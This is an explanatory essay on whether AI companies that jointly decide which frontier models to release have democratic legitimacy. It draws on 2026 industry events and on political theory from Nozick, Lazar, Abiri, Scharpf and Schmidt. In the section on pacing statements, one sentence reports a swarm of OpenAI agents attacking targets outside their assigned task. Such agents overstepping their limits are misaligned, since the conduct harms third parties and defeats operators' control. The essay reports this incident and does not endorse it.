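# Democratic legitimacy of AI companies jointly deciding which frontier models are released

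## What would a group of AI companies decide, and does such a group exist?

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each decide for themselves when to release a new model to the public, who may use it and what it will refuse to do. In 2026 they began to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, and three of them planned a common standards body.

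Such coordination raises a question of democratic legitimacy, where legitimacy means the right to make decisions that others ought to accept. Companies that jointly decided which models to release would be deciding for their customers and for others who never bought anything from them, such as a hospital whose software a model could break into or a patient whom a withheld model might have helped. Whether the companies have that right depends largely on what the group decides and how firmly its decisions bind members, and words like "coordination" and "self-regulation" are used for arrangements that differ widely on both points.

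### What a release decision contains

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The threshold moves with every new model, and the companies have not agreed on where it lies. Four of them proposed a definition in July 2023, when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large, versatile models whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only models better than any that already exist, so a model would drop out of the category soon after its launch. "At or near" avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide how near. Whoever decides that also determines whose models come under any common rules, which is a large part of the power at stake.

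A release decision covers whether to make a model available and, if so, to whom, when and with what safeguards. After a full release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a paid programming interface. The model stays on the company's computers, so the company can still tighten the safeguards or take the model down. If the company publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy and run it. Just Security's April 2026 legal commentary *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stressed that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published.

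A company can restrict all or part of a model to selected users. When OpenAI announced its Astra model on 1 September 2026, it promised a broad release but added that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would at first get Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Access to the same model thus depended on the user and the task. A group making such decisions jointly would often be ruling on a capability, such as breaking into computers, and only indirectly on a model.

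Delay is the mildest form of withholding. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Strictly, only the schedule change was a release decision. Postponing training is part of what the companies call pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve. But the two are hard to separate, because an agreement on pace would determine which capabilities reach the public and when, even if no one voted on a release.

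Outright refusal to release a model is hard to observe, since a company need not announce a model it never sells. The developer can also keep using the withheld model itself, including to build its next one. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model in this way.

### Four arrangements

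In the simplest arrangement, one company decides alone whether to release a model. It follows its own policy and the law, it can reverse its decision a week later, and its competitors can do the opposite.

Companies can also agree informally. They tell one another, in public or in private, that they will all do roughly the same thing, and only reputation and the expectation that the others will go along hold them to it. Outsiders can find it very hard to distinguish such an agreement from several firms independently reaching the same conclusion in the same week.

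A voluntary standards body is more formal but not necessarily more powerful. Its members write standards for testing models or reporting accidents, but a member that follows them fully still decides whether to release its own models.

When a body's vote binds its members, each company gives up in advance its right to decide alone. If the body votes to withhold a model, a member that wanted to launch it must hold back. Only this arrangement produces a joint release decision in the full sense, one that the members make together and treat as binding on each of them. "Developer consortium" is a broader term for any group of competing AI companies that sets common rules or makes common decisions.

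As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a body whose vote binds its member companies on releases. Companies routinely make these decisions alone. Some form of informal agreement exists between them, though its extent is for the courts to decide. A voluntary standards body has existed since 2023, and a more ambitious one is being prepared.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to the pacing statements

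Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to identify best practices, support safety research and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Its most concrete early product is a library of shared tests. The founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. They promised an advisory board whose members have a range of backgrounds, an executive board, a charter, and consultation with governments and civil society. Google's text of the announcement does not give the Forum a say over any member's releases.

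Cooperation stayed technical for some time after that. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Each tested models the other had already made public, so a bad result could embarrass the competitor but not stop a launch.

A single company made the most consequential decision to withhold a model in this period. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a broad release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of these were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's developers have not yet found or repaired. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small number of critical-infrastructure providers access to the model and committed $100 million to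 help them fix such flaws. Just Security approved of the choice but found the situation alarming, because no regulator could have required the restriction and no government could have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone.

Project Glasswing also shows that choosing who gets access to a model means choosing who is protected first. Firms on Anthropic's list could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools, while other firms had to wait. There was no public procedure for deciding which firms belonged on the list. The restriction also did not fully hold, as reports emerged within weeks that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models.

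In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development as a whole did not exist. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

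The chief executives followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked targets outside their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Under his definition of pacing, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

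Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators' access. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support, a reference to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

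Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories aligned within nine hours. The endorsements contained few specifics. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Altman also promised outside evaluators the same employee-level access, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The four companies shared a direction, but the only concrete pledge was one that two of them made separately. None of the four publicly undertook to hold back a particular model or to accept a decision made by the others.

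A lawsuit filed by 21 September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On their own, the public statements look more like parallel endorsements than a deal. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a common standards body even before Amodei's essay appeared, according to people who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Talks about standards do not amount to a promise to slow development.

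### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from a July proposal by Hassabis for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US securities brokers. By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

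Nearly all the public detail about SAFA comes from *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, a 24 September article in The Information that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The three companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Other outlets repeated the article's details, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

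The fullest of these accounts is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to this account, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors and accredit them. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

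Membership was just as unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it would have to define the frontier, which has long been difficult. 李 reported that the planners did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The working group had discussed several former government officials for the leadership: Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. It had also discussed the venture investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation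 and advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. The companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to another Chinese financial site, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). They had not yet contacted others on the list. Both candidates for scientific adviser could have conflicts of interest. Amodei offered METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, so Barnes could end up advising the body that accredits METR, and Christiano's board seat gives him a role in governing OpenAI, which SAFA would assess.

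The companies did not set out to do this without the state. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 also mentions public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. That gave the companies some encouragement but fell well short of a public mandate, in which a law gives a private body limited authority under the supervision of a public agency.

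SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to the Hong Kong outlet now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan noted that nobody had set out how SAFA would enforce them. None of these accounts mentions a veto over releases. The comparison with FINRA can mislead because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, while SAFA would be a private body without such supervision.

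However, a standard could work as a veto. If SAFA wrote a test for dangerous capabilities and its members signed a contract not to deploy any model that failed, SAFA would control releases without voting on them. There is no report of such a contract, but it would take only one clause in the membership terms. Those terms do not exist yet, so it will be important to check them for such a clause once they are written.

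There is no report that SAFA had launched by 6 December 2026. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police", but two months later VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. The same day, Anthropic's Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, arguing that only law can make every company comply. His proposal suggests that the companies do not believe they already have a way to bind one another.

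### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026

The nearest thing to joint withholding so far concerns research findings about cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

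Anthropic had handled earlier results differently. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. At the end of November, the company disclosed another attack, on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which would take an impractical amount of computing power. The company seems to publish when no live systems are at risk and keep quiet when they might be. In December OpenAI took the same course, in the same document.

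The two companies withheld knowledge, but they did not announce that they were withholding any model because of it, or that they were pausing the research. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies come closest to a joint release decision in one sentence of the statement, where they say that both are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Two competitors are therefore restricting the same capability at the same time, and they announced this together. But the statement contains no common rule and no promise by either company to the other, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards at any time without breaking any term of it.

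Even this loose arrangement gave some people information that others lacked. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. The same day, eight companies, including Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to move to the new standards as soon as possible, and most of the organisations they were addressing had to trust them that the move was urgent.

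It is also unclear how much of the restraint the companies chose themselves. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause their work on breaking encryption, and that it is not known whether all of them did. He says that Google, to a lesser extent, was among the companies that had told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress, but Google did not sign the statement of 5 December. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

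If that is right, the government can now stop a release in practice, whereas in April Just Security described a government with no means of doing so. However, VandeHei identifies neither the models nor any legal basis for blocking them. The companies' statement mentions only "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. An outsider cannot tell from this which restrictions Anthropic and OpenAI chose themselves and which officials requested.

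## Why would companies need authority to hold back their own products?

If Anthropic and OpenAI chose some of those restrictions themselves, the obvious defence is that they were entitled to. Companies often shelve products, turn away customers and cancel launches without anyone questioning their authority to do so. The developer owns the model, a sale requires both parties to agree, and withholding a product does not wrong people who have no claim to it.

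Nozick (1974) developed this argument in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a libertarian defence of property rights, using a similar case. A medical researcher makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Sick people would be better off if he sold it more freely, but he has taken nothing from them, because anyone can still buy the chemicals and the drug would not exist without him. A company that trains a model and does not release it looks much like this researcher.

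Nozick also denied that people are entitled to a say in a decision just because it greatly affects them. Later in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he describes a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice matters enormously to all four, but none has a right to vote on it. In his other examples, musicians whose income depended on the conductor Arturo Toscanini had no right to a say in his retirement, and people who borrow a bus for a year and arrange their lives around it have no right to keep it when the owner returns. The bus example is the closest to AI, because a customer may build a business on a model that the developer later withdraws.

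Nozick did set a limit on property rights, which he took from John Locke. Nobody can acquire full ownership of something if other people end up worse off because they are no longer free to use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if his is the only one because the others dried up. The limit also covers owners who act "in coordination with others", so companies could not escape it by each withholding only its own model. But he expected it to matter only in something like a catastrophe, and people who never receive a new model usually still have everything they had before.

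Nozick's remarks on patents give a developer consortium less support. He reasoned that somebody else would probably have made the same invention later, so a patent should expire after roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken. When one AI company shelves a model, the public can expect a competitor to offer something similar before long, but not if all the leading companies shelve it together. Nozick did not draw this conclusion, and he could answer that nobody has a right to a competitor's willingness to sell. Still, if the test is what people would otherwise have had, a joint refusal deprives them of more than a single company's refusal does.

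### When every leading supplier agrees

A seller's terms are acceptable largely because the buyer can go elsewhere. The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that this holds for digital services even now. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that consent counts morally only if the person had a reasonable alternative, and that opting out of digital life altogether is too burdensome to be one. An agreement among all the leading developers would narrow the alternatives further.

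An agreement among the frontier laboratories would not remove other suppliers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of who controls the pace of frontier AI, points out that such an agreement does not bind other developers, and that nobody can slow those developers down. How much this helps a buyer depends on how far behind they are. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a US government test in which models had to build working attacks on software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, scored 57.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's own best public model scored 38.1. A business that wants help with its correspondence could accept a gap like that, but one that needs to find flaws in its own software before attackers do might not. The reply that buyers have nowhere else to go is therefore sound for some capabilities,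 for as long as the consortium's lead lasts.

### Choosing who gets a capability

Anthropic gave Mythos to some organisations and not to others, which treats them less equally than refusing everyone would. Mosk compared 13 large US firms that had access with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by about two thirds.

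The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic picked the firms, Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules, and the data do not show whether users installed the repairs. Still, the difference is large enough that it is hard to describe the choice of recipients as a private matter between a seller and its customers. Mosk likens the choice to an export control because a private restriction allocated a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models months earlier, so their exclusion came from its ordinary terms of sale, which began to have the effect of foreign policy once the product was powerful enough.

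Exclusion affected outsiders differently. Independent researchers who hunt for flaws for bounties had no access to Mythos and had to compete with it. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. As a side effect, some firms without the model got more help from human researchers, though they had no part in the decision.

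Choosing the recipients fairly would have required Anthropic to make political choices that a private company has no standing to make for other people, however conscientious its staff. If it had decided to protect democracies first, it would have had to say which states count as democratic, which side to equip where two factions claim to govern the same country, when to cut off an ally that was sliding into autocracy, and how to respond to a powerful undemocratic state that demanded what its smaller neighbours had received. Under a plainer rule, such as "credible defenders first", it would still have had to decide who counts as a credible defender. An American company will tend to think of the firms that run the infrastructure its American customers use, while a citizen of a smaller country might name their own government's cybersecurity agency.

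That argument is persuasive when a company chooses which governments get access to a model, but it does not cover every refusal to sell. A company that withheld Mythos from everyone would not have had to make that choice, though it would also have left thousands of flaws for attackers to find.

### Lazar on power that governs

Lazar offers a way to separate the choices owners may make freely from those that need authority. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To govern, in his account, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution functions. Both states and companies can do this. OpenAI was governing in this sense when it decided which requests GPT-4 would refuse.

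He thinks that power over others is not always wrong, but that it conflicts with three values: individual liberty, people's standing as equals, and a community's ability to shape its shared life. Those who hold such power therefore have to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the ones using it.

A good purpose satisfies only the "what". On the "how", Lazar wants power limited to the minimum its purpose requires. The powerful should follow rules known in advance, treat like cases alike, and give people they decide against the reasons and a chance to contest the decision. The public must also be able to replace those in power. On the "who", he argues that the authority to govern must come from the governed through democratic processes, and that competence does not confer a right to rule. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for how power is exercised and "authority" for who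 may exercise it. Legitimacy in the wider sense of a right to decide includes both.

From this Lazar derives a duty of publicity, which requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to work out whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish cannot prove the appointment, and he doubts that the order gives anyone a reason to obey. The duty allows some secrecy. An army need not explain its decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them, in a secure setting, to representatives of the people it protects. Anthropic and OpenAI partly met this duty when they reported their cryptographic findings to the US government, but people in other countries, who rely on the same cryptography, had no representative in those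 conversations.

Lazar was writing about computer systems that people use to govern. Whether his account extends to release decisions depends mainly on whether those decisions govern anyone. He can accept Nozick's example of the suitors, and gives a similar one: a woman who does not return someone's love has power over that person, but whom she loves is entirely her own affair. A company that shelves one model for its own reasons is arguably in the same position, since it disappoints people without setting a rule for them. A consortium that defined the frontier, wrote the tests and held its members to the results would set and enforce norms for most of a market. It might reply that it governs only its members, who have agreed. But Lazar says that people who share data that reveals something about their friends cannot consent to the burdens on their friends' behalf, and companies likewise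 cannot consent for the other people their agreement affects.

### Why publishing principles does not authorise them

Democratic authority has to come from a body that can confer it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Gilad Abiri (2026), a legal scholar at Peking University, argues that AI has a "political community deficit", by which he means that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves. His earlier paper, *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2025), used the phrase for a deficit in the technology: an AI system cannot join the public discussion through which a community forms its values and comes to accept its laws. On that definition, even a system run by an elected government would have the deficit. The later definition suits release decisions better, because people make those decisions and lack an institution to answer to.

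Abiri's example is the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape the values and behaviour of its Claude models. He considers it the most sophisticated document of its kind and admires its candour. But he separates openness from authority: "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs." Readers learn what the company has decided but gain no way to change it. The same point applies to a standards body such as the planned SAFA, which could publish every test and threshold and still have no right to impose them on anyone outside its membership.

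Someone has to make these decisions, and Abiri accepts that Anthropic makes them thoughtfully, but he denies that thoughtfulness can replace authorisation. He wants the public to help write constitutions like Anthropic's, though he says the right form of public institution for this is still unsettled.

A dispute over military use shows how awkward Abiri's position can become. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. On the property argument, the company had only declined to sell on the buyer's terms. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting a government harder than any other major AI company has, but he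 thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should settle whether AI picks bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage. The department, however, was part of an elected government, and even if Anthropic lacked the authority to settle the matter, it does not follow that the department had it.

### Who should have a say?

Political theorists have a principle that might determine who should belong to the institution Abiri says is missing. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions gain a milder climate and others get worse storms. Texas does not mind and the federal government hardly notices, while people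 abroad, who may lose the most, have no democratic means of objecting. A company that released a dangerous model with its own government's approval would put foreigners in much the same position.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, to whom many trace the modern version of the principle, applied it only to governments, but many later theorists extend it to companies. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, and saw at once that it could entitle people to vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. Robert Goodin accepts that consequence and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

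Including everyone is less absurd for frontier AI than it sounds, since a model that can break into any major operating system potentially affects anyone with a phone. But a principle that includes everyone does not identify a particular group. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of an electorate. In *Equity, Social Justice and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren tries to keep the principle manageable by counting only essential interests, those in developing oneself and in running one's own life. A patient waiting for a treatment would presumably qualify, but a programmer who wanted a faster assistant would not.

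Even with the membership settled, its members would not all have the same amount at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, compare three ways of dividing the votes:

- Each person's vote on a decision could grow with how much that decision affects them, which is the rule they defend.
- Everyone could get the same total voting power, to spread over all the decisions that affect them.
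- Votes could carry more weight for people who are worse off.

To support their choice, Angell and Huseby imagine three people facing three decisions, each of which matters a great deal to one person and slightly to the other two. With equal votes, the two who hardly care can defeat the third every time. The same could happen on a large scale in a vote on withholding a medical capability, where millions who feel slightly safer without it could outvote the few patients who badly need it. Their rule would protect the patients, but only if someone could measure how much each person stood to gain or lose, which even the developer of a new model may not know. Investors would also claim large stakes. Angell and Huseby reply that money at stake is not the same as the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it.

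The principle is more useful in a modest role. Fung and Gray suggest treating it as a tripwire. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, something may be wrong and the decision deserves a closer look. Influence can include a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-makers to review the effects on others, as well as a vote. None of this refutes Nozick, who would say that affected people have no right to a say in a decision that is someone else's to make. Whether a release decision is the company's to make depends partly on whether it decides to release the model or hold it back.

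### Releasing and withholding

Nozick thought owners' rights are limited by the rights of other people. Some ways of affecting others violate their rights, such as killing them, and some do not, such as retiring from an orchestra. Withholding a model is usually like retiring. Releasing a model that helps strangers break into a hospital is harder to classify. The attacker commits the crime, but the company has knowingly raised the risk to a hospital that may never have dealt with it. Neither paying customers nor other developers can consent to that risk on the hospital's behalf, even if five companies agree that the model is safe enough to sell.

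Releasing therefore seems to need more justification than withholding, and publishing a model's weights needs the most, because nobody can take them back. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns against equating publication with democracy, as defenders of publication sometimes do. Open models let more people build with AI, but private laboratories should probably have less influence over the decision to open them.

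The difference shrinks when withholding is only partial. A developer that keeps using a model it withholds from the public gains an advantage over everyone else. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who dies before the release. The case for caution is weaker where a limited release protects people. Mosk found no increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited after the selected firms began disclosing more of them, though we cannot tell from his data what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone.

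Whether a decision needs authority also depends on how many companies make it. One developer can expose the whole world to a capability, whatever its competitors do, but unless it is far ahead, it can't keep a capability from the world for long without their holding back as well. A release can thus call for authority when a single company makes it, while withholding mostly does so when companies act together or one of them has a long lead. The analogy with Nozick's researcher fails for a consortium because he decides about his own drug and can change his mind tomorrow, while a company that has bound itself to a joint decision has given up that freedom and given its competitors a say in what it may sell and to whom.

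## What would make such a decision legitimate?

A contract can oblige the developers who signed it to accept a joint decision, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the European Union, whose institutions make rules for much of a continent without a government that voters could remove. Their criteria for legitimacy apply fairly well to a developer consortium.

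Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build the world's most capable models and have agreed by contract to decide by majority vote which models to release. Cedar has trained a model that speeds up drug research but can also break into hospital software. Alder and Birch vote to withhold it for six months so that software makers can fix the flaws it can exploit. Cedar votes against the delay but complies. The companies, the model and all figures about them are fictional.

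### By the people, for the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, gives two reasons why people could have a moral duty to obey a collective decision they dislike. He draws both from Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people. A decision has input legitimacy ("by the people") when it comes from the preferences of those it binds, who take part in it or elect the people who do. It has output legitimacy ("for the people") when it serves their common interest by solving problems that individual action, the market and voluntary cooperation could not solve. Scharpf also counts courts, constitutional rights and similar checks under output legitimacy, because they keep those in power from serving themselves or abusing a minority.

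The vote's claim to input legitimacy is strongest in relation to Cedar, which joined knowing that it could lose. Scharpf cites the Roman-law maxim that someone who has consented to a thing cannot claim damages for it. But Cedar's consent counts for less if it had little choice about joining, as would be the case if cloud providers and insurers dealt only with members.

Majority support does less to legitimize the decision than it seems to. Scharpf argues that majority rule is legitimate only among people who already see themselves as a group, because only then can the losers trust the winners to care about their welfare. He cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's example of Germany absorbing Denmark and giving the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still not regard this as self-government. Alder and Birch have even less of a bond with Cedar, since they compete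 with it and every month that its model stays off the market helps their sales.

Unanimity would remove Cedar's complaint, but it would also let the developer of a dangerous model veto any attempt to hold it back. Scharpf sees this weakness in consensual government generally, where the search for agreement can prevent any effective solution when interests conflict. Neither voting rule gives a hospital or a patient a part in the decision.

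Approval by one country's elected government would still leave people in other countries without a say. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates might be legitimate in Germany but could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them.

### Between the vote and the result

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2013) added a third criterion, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process that turns the public's input into policy. She judges that process by its effectiveness, accountability, transparency, and openness to the groups it affects. In the invented case, we would ask whether the companies tested the model competently, published their reasons, heard from hospitals and drug researchers, and kept their sales departments out of the decision.

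Schmidt thinks that input and output can partly make up for each other. Citizens may accept little say in a policy that works well, or mediocre results from a policy they chose. Better throughput, meaning a better process, does not make up for missing participation or a bad policy, but a corrupt or incompetent process damages both input and output. She cites a European commissioner under Jacques Santer who signed a large contract for her personal dentist to do research on HIV. The scandal hurt the whole Commission's standing and obscured its work on the euro and the Union's enlargement. Similarly, if it came out that Alder had used the six months to rush a rival product to market, few people would believe that the vote had been about safety. But even perfect minutes of the meeting would not give patients a say in the decision.

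Schmidt supports this asymmetry with cases rather than measurements. She defines legitimacy by what citizens find acceptable and do accept, so her claim is mainly about acceptance. Her point about good procedure seems to hold for the right to decide as well, since a fair hearing before someone without authority does not give that person authority. Her point about bad procedure needs a qualification, because a delay that saves lives still saves them if somebody lied about the reasons for it. But outsiders depend on the companies for nearly everything they know about the danger, so once they catch the companies lying, they lose their grounds for believing that the delay saved anyone.

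Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies a similar argument to private power over AI. He too means acceptance by "legitimacy". Online platforms, he observes, have copied the look of public institutions, with written rules, professional decision-makers and appeals. This can make their decisions less arbitrary, but it authorises them no more than publishing a constitution does: "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." He wants regulation to follow three principles:

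- Integration places the making of rules in institutions that the public already recognises as having authority.
- Familiarity puts rules and reasons into forms that ordinary people know and can follow.
- Contestation gives people who object an impartial second look, with a remedy if they are right.

The three companies could make substantial progress towards familiarity and contestation by publishing a plain rulebook and setting up an independent appeals panel. They cannot achieve integration as long as they decide in a private meeting.

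Treating acceptance as proof of a right to decide is dangerous. Abiri also cites research on China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that the form of law alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people more willing to regard policies as legitimate, including online censorship. A consortium with well-drafted bylaws might win acceptance in the same way. Abiri expects acceptance based on form alone to be fragile, especially in democracies, but it could easily last six months.

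Private bodies have an obvious motive to work on procedure, because they can improve it without giving up control. In *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, Haggart and Iglesias Keller used Schmidt's three criteria to examine schemes for governing online platforms, including Facebook's Oversight Board. They found that schemes without roots in a democratic state tend to concentrate on throughput and neglect input.

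Schmidt argues that central banks and other expert agencies, which also decide without a public vote, work in the "shadow of politics" because elected politicians created them and can change both the agencies and their decisions. A consortium might cite these agencies as a precedent, but while a legislature could forbid the agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar, no legislature set it up or gave it a task.

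### When is the delay worth its cost?

For output legitimacy, the harm that the delay can be expected to prevent has to be greater than the benefit it costs. Withholding is worthwhile when

p × H > B × t

where p is the probability that the delay prevents the harm, H the size of the harm, B the benefit lost per month, and t the number of months.

Suppose an attack on hospitals using Cedar's model would do $300 billion of damage, counting deaths and injuries in money, and each month without the model costs the public $0.5 billion in slower research. A six-month delay then costs $3 billion and breaks even when p is 1%.

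| p | Expected harm prevented (p × H) | Benefit lost (B × t) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | Release |
| 1% | $3 billion | $3 billion | Neither |
| 2% | $6 billion | $3 billion | Withhold |

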